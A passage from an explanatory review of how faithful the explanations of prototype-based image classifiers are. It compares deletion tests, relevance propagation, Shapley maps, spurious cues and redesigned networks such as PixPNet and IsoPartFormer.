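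Another weakness of the repair is that the alignment loss trains for nearly the same thing that the test measures. Both take the top 10% of the heat map, change what lies outside it and compare the similarity maps or scores. But training blacks out the surroundings while the test searches for harmful patterns, so the improvement does carry over to changes not used in training. The gain from random masking on birds is more convincing because masking doesn't use the highlighted area. Even so, a network could pass by becoming less sensitive to noise in general, without drawing more of its score from the patch.

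### Removing pixels instead of attacking them

A simpler check is to delete parts of the photograph and see how the score changes. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) does this for several part-based networks, including a ProtoPNet with a vision transformer as its backbone. A transformer divides the image into small patches and repeatedly updates each patch's vector with information from all the others. Information can therefore mix even more than in a convolutional network, where it spreads layer by layer.

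Tomczyk and colleagues took 200 test photographs of birds and replaced the pixels of each explained region with the average colour. In ProtoPNet, the region retained 83.7% of its original evidence. When they kept the region and removed the other explained regions, its evidence changed by 49.0%. Across the five part-based networks they tested, using the average colour, blur or noise, between 62% and 108% of the evidence remained after the region's own pixels were replaced.

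Tomczyk and colleagues also made the networks process each explained region alone. ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 42.6%. Part of that drop must come from the unfamiliar input, because the network had only processed whole photographs before. Retraining its last layers on isolated regions raised accuracy only to 54.3%, so, at least for this design, the regions in the explanation did not hold enough information to support the original accuracy. The choice of regions also affects the result. ProtoViT, another transformer-based network, fell to 0.7% with its own regions but reached 44.8% with regions they supplied.

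A similarity score need not be zero where nothing matches, so the 83.7% does not directly measure how much evidence came from elsewhere. A comparison within the paper's own network, IsoPartFormer, gives a better idea. After a region's pixels were removed, the network retained 86.0% of that region's evidence with ordinary mixing between patches, but only 5.9% when it processed each region separately.

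## Can a better map or a redesigned network make the explanation faithful?

Upsampling is the easiest part of the explanation to replace, because the network does not use it for classification. Researchers have tried keeping the trained network and using a better method to trace each score back to the pixels. They have also tried rebuilding the network so that each cell depends only on pixels inside its patch.

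### A cue that the maps hid and a bias that they invented

A poor map can hide a spurious cue. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) put a yellow square resembling a sticky note on every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs, then trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class. The network recognised all the marked stop signs in the test set, but only 6.5% of the unmarked ones.

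None of the upsampled maps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, though two seemed to cover part of it. A user who wanted to remove the cue would delete those two prototypes. Deleting them cut accuracy on marked signs from 100% to 21.6%, which seemed to confirm the choice. But when Gautam and colleagues retrained the last layer, which only reweights the remaining prototypes, accuracy on marked signs rose back to 88.8%. Accuracy on unmarked signs stayed at 38.2%, so the other eight prototypes must have carried the cue too.

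The deletion tests were also misleading. Deleting other prototypes, one or two at a time, had left accuracy at 100%, probably because the rest could make up for them. Anyone who checked the maps by deleting prototypes without retraining would have blamed the same two. In a second network, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, the maps pointed to two different prototypes, but deleting those had no effect on marked signs. More precise maps showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square, some more strongly than others.

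An unfaithful map can also make a network look worse than it is. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, examined a ProtoTree trained on birds. They counted a prototype as background if less than 5% of the map's highest-rated pixels (the top 2%) lay on the bird. With upsampling, 35.4% of the prototypes counted as background, as did 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs. With a more faithful map of the same network, both figures fell to 0.5%, and only one prototype still counted as background.

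That criterion is lenient, since a prototype passes even if 90% of its highlighted pixels are foliage. The 0.5% figure shows that nearly all the prototypes respond to some of the bird, but they could also depend on the background. Some prototypes really are in the background. For a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone, the better map still put 10% of the prototypes there, compared with 15.4% with upsampling.

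### Tracing a score back to the pixels

The better map in both studies came from Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which Gautam and colleagues introduced. It adapts an older saliency method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through the layers and divides it up on the way. For one prototype and one photograph, PRP works as follows:

1. Assign the whole similarity score to the best-matching cell. The other cells get nothing, because the network discards their scores.
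2. Divide the score among the numbers in that cell's vector, of which this network has 128. Each number's share is proportional to 1 / (δ + ε), where δ is its squared difference from the corresponding number in the prototype and ε is a small constant.
3. Pass the shares back through the convolutional layers. Each value divides its share among the values that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions.
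4. At the first layer, divide the shares among the pixels with a similar rule that takes account of the lowest and highest possible pixel values.

In step 2, three numbers with squared differences of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.2 would receive about 77%, 19% and 4% of the relevance they share. Because step 3 uses the backbone's own weights, PRP would trace the misplaced signal in Wolf and colleagues' small counterexample back to the correct corner.

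These rules are still choices. Projection makes the prototype identical to a cell of its training photograph, so when step 2 is used to draw the prototype itself, every difference is zero and all 128 numbers get equal shares, whatever they represent.

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared maps with a deletion test. They masked the pixels that a map rated highest, in steps of 0.1% of the photograph up to 2%, and recomputed the score at the original cell each time. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly. They summarised each map's results as the area under the curve of score against pixels deleted, scaled so that 200 means deletion had no effect and 0 means the score fell to zero at once.

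The table gives the results for prototypes in their own training photographs. SmoothGrad, another saliency method, measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over noisy copies of the image.

| Network and photographs | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, birds | 196 | 153 | 181 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 192 | 150 | 175 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 91 | 61 | 68 |
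| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped birds | 78 | 62 | 74 |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped birds | 82 | 77 | 74 |

For ProtoTree on birds, 196 means that on average 98% of the score remained, so the pixels that upsampling highlighted had little effect on it. PRP did clearly better. For ProtoPNet with VGG-19, PRP's advantage was small, and SmoothGrad did slightly better than PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues suspect that cropping explains this, because when the bird fills the picture, even a badly placed patch is likely to cover something important.

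ProtoPNet's lower figures do not mean that its maps are more faithful than ProtoTree's, because its similarity score falls much faster near a perfect match. A prototype matches its own training photograph perfectly. Increasing the squared distance from zero to 0.01 halves ProtoPNet's score but would lower ProtoTree's, exp(−d²), by only 1%. On test photographs, where matches are imperfect, the figures for ProtoPNet with VGG-19 were 148 for upsampling and 139 for PRP.

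### How much of the photograph does a prototype use?

Xu-Darme and colleagues also used deletion to estimate how local the prototypes are. They deleted up to 10% of the photograph and measured how much had to be removed before the average score fell below a fifth of its original value. This took less than 2% of the pixels for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, and around 7% for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19. If these figures measure the effective receptive field, a patch covering 5% of the image is about the right size, even if upsampling puts it in the wrong place.

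Wolf and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion with Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are pixels, and the quantity to divide is the distance between a prototype and its nearest cell. For a pixel i and a set S of other pixels, the effect of adding the pixel is:

f(S with i) − f(S)

where f is the distance that the network computes when a neutral baseline value replaces every pixel outside the set. The Shapley value averages this effect over all sets of each size, and then over all sizes.

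Shapley values add up exactly to the difference between the distance for the full photograph and the distance for the baseline image, and a pixel that never affects the distance gets a value of zero. Wolf and colleagues call a method faithful only if it meets these and several similar requirements. They say layer-wise relevance propagation fails one of these requirements because it can give different maps for two networks that always produce the same output. PRP builds on that method, so the objection applies to it too.

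A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible sets of pixels, so Wolf and colleagues had to approximate the average. Even the approximation took about 90 minutes for one image on a data-centre graphics processor. They also removed the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity score, so their maps explain a slightly altered network.

To test the maps, they replaced the pixels of each prototype's training photograph with zeros, starting with the most important, and measured how far the squared distance rose from zero. A more negative score means a larger rise. With a ResNeXt-50 backbone on bird images, the Shapley maps scored −3.72 and upsampling scored −0.000446. The scores differed by more than a factor of a thousand in all eight experiments.

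The thousandfold gap is hard to compare with Xu-Darme and colleagues' modest differences, because near a perfect match even a tiny change in distance changes the score substantially. If 0.000446 and 3.72 are squared distances, they would lower the usual ProtoPNet score from 9.2 to about 7.5 and 0.2, respectively. That is still a large advantage over upsampling, but Wolf and colleagues did not compare their maps with PRP or SmoothGrad, which require far less computation.

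Wolf and colleagues concluded from the maps that prototypes draw on most of the image. The bird maps included large areas of background, though the outlines of heads, tails and beaks were visible. In one network trained on chest X-rays, however, most of the image had little effect on the prototypes. Wolf and colleagues made these judgments by eye and did not report what share of a match came from outside the usual patch.

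The two findings could both be true. Suppose a cell matches its prototype only when a beak and the surrounding foliage are both present. Deleting the beak destroys the match, so a deletion test would find a small decisive area, but deletion can't show that those few pixels are enough for a match. The beak and the foliage would have equal Shapley values, because neither produces the match alone.

Both tests also use unnatural images, with pixels masked or missing. Masking can disturb a network in ways unrelated to the information removed. Xu-Darme and colleagues limited their main comparison to 2% of the image for that reason, so their 7% estimate exceeds their own limit. Shapley values average over images with most of the pixels missing. Many tiny contributions can also cover a map but add up to little.

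Adding pixels back is a more direct way to find out how many are enough for a full match. Carmichael and colleagues did this with several prototype networks, starting from random noise and restoring the most important pixels first. With VGG-16, they had to restore 32.0% of the pixels before the score recovered fully, even when they ranked pixels with the better of two maps. With a shortened ResNet-50, they had to restore 72.8% using the best of three maps. A better map might lower these figures, and the remaining noise may also hold the score down. Still, the results suggest that a full match usually takes much more of the image than the few percent whose loss destroys it.

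### Back to explaining after the fact

PRP and Shapley maps are after-the-fact explanations, which prototype networks were meant to avoid. Rudin argued that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, and a user of PRP has to trust a separate one for every patch. Carmichael and colleagues reject these methods, citing evidence that after-the-fact explanations can be inconsistent, unfaithful and open to manipulation.

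But upsampling is also an after-the-fact method, and Schlinge and colleagues treat it as one, so replacing it with PRP loses nothing the original explanation had. The saliency method also has to explain only a single similarity score, not the whole decision, and anyone can still check how the scores add up.

The greater problem is that PRP does not reliably outperform upsampling. In Carmichael and colleagues' tests, PRP recovered the score faster than upsampling on a shortened ResNet-18, with an area under the recovery curve of 0.95 against 0.88, but did worse on a shortened ResNet-50, with 0.34 against 0.42. Carmichael and colleagues were proposing a rival method, but Schlinge and colleagues, who were not, also got mixed results. In their noise test, with PRP highlighting 5% of each bird photograph, the maps worked best for PIP-Net, while ProtoPNet's prototypes depended on wider regions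 than those highlighted. The cut-off may partly explain this, since any map that shows only 5% of the pixels will miss influences spread across the image.

Better maps do not close the semantic gap either. In all three networks that Schlinge and colleagues tested, the highlighted area rarely stayed on the same body part from one photograph to the next. They could often guess a prototype's meaning from one image, but its matches in other images suggested something different. Their ProtoPNet and ProtoPool networks were 5–10% less accurate than the originals on birds and cars, and PIP-Net was 8% below its original results, so fully tuned networks might behave somewhat better.

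### Limiting what a cell can see

The alignment loss of Sacha and colleagues encourages a network to rely on the patch. Carmichael and colleagues designed their network, PixPNet, so that a cell cannot use anything outside a known region. They cut the backbone off at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are still small, and calculate each cell's field exactly. The explanation highlights the whole field of the best-matching cell, with no upsampling.

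Smaller fields cost accuracy. The table gives results on full bird photographs for backbones cut at different depths.

| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 8.3% of the image | 72.9% |
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16 | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG-13, cut later | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG-16, cut later | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |

A field of 8.3% would fill a square about 65 pixels wide, a plausible size for a head or a wing. Accuracy is 8.9 points higher when the field covers the full image, but the backbones also differ in depth and design, so field size may not account for the whole gain. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only prototype network that truly localises to object parts, and its accuracy as competitive. But in the most accurate version, the cells' receptive fields cover the entire photograph, so no network in the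 table has both the best accuracy and small parts.

But the comparison with older networks may be unfair to PixPNet. Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's published code used test-set accuracy to guide training, and that its successors' code had no separate validation set either. This could have inflated the older networks' accuracies.

PixPNet guarantees that no pixel outside the highlighted region can affect the score, but the user does not know which pixels inside the region did affect it.

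Transformers need a different solution, because their patches exchange information across the whole image from the start. Researchers found similar faults in 2025 in language models that classify text with prototypes. For images, Tomczyk and colleagues proposed isolated part graphs. Their network, IsoPartFormer, divides the object into six parts without using part labels and runs the transformer on each part separately, with all other patches removed. Some evidence depends on how parts relate, so the network also processes each pair of parts together in its last few layers. The result is attributed to the pair, and the terms for the individual parts stay unchanged.

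Each part k then contributes this term to the total for a class:

s × w × (cos(part, prototype) − 1)

Here s is a learned scale, w is the share of the object that the part covers, and the cosine measures how closely the part's vector aligns with the class's prototype. The cosine is at most 1, so the term penalizes mismatch. A part that covers 20% of the object lowers the class's score by 0.02s if the cosine is 0.9, and by 0.08s if it is 0.6. The pairs add similar penalties, and the network predicts the class with the highest total.

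Isolating the parts made IsoPartFormer only 0.7 to 3.2 points less accurate on birds, aircraft and cars than the same model with ordinary mixing, and its largest version reached 91.9% on birds. When Tomczyk and colleagues removed a part, the contributions predicted the effect with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.34 for the best competitor and 0.17 for ProtoPNet. When they replaced a part with the same part from a bird of another species, the terms for the other parts hardly changed.

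This is the strongest answer so far to spatial misalignment, but its guarantee takes the division into parts as given, and a change elsewhere on the object can still alter a part's share w. Like PixPNet, the method does not identify the important pixels within a part. The prototypes are learned vectors that need not equal any training patch, so the training image in the explanation is only a close example, which is a weaker link than ProtoPNet's projection step gave.

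The benefit to people is also uncertain. In a pilot study with 33 participants, those who saw IsoPartFormer's explanations correctly predicted the model's decision 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ProtoViT and 33.3% for PDiscoFormer. Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer.

### Showing enough prototypes to guarantee the answer

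Even if the patches are placed correctly, the few prototypes displayed may not be enough to determine the predicted class. Soria and colleagues address this with abductive latent explanations, which list enough similarity scores to prove that the network's prediction follows from them.

The simplest version starts with the highest-scoring prototype and adds the next highest until the list guarantees the prediction. Every prototype not yet listed must score between the lowest possible value and the lowest score on the list. Suppose classes A and B have two prototypes each, with weights of 1 for their own class and 0 for the other. A's prototypes score 4 and 3, and B's score 2 and 1. Listing only the 4 doesn't prove that A wins, because B's two prototypes could score up to 4 each. Once the list includes the 3, A has 7 points and B can have at most 6, so A must win.

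A more efficient version uses the geometry of the vectors. If two prototypes are 5 units apart and a cell is 1 unit from one of them, it must be between 4 and 6 units from the other. In ProtoPNet, the second prototype's score for that cell can then be at most about 0.06. Earlier work derived such bounds for ordinary distances, and Soria and colleagues extended them to networks that compare angles or use probability distributions.

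These proofs start from the latent vectors, so they guarantee the step from similarity scores to class but not the step from pixels to scores. A list of scores can prove that the network had to predict "Lincoln sparrow" even when the patches shown beside those scores mark the wrong part of the image.
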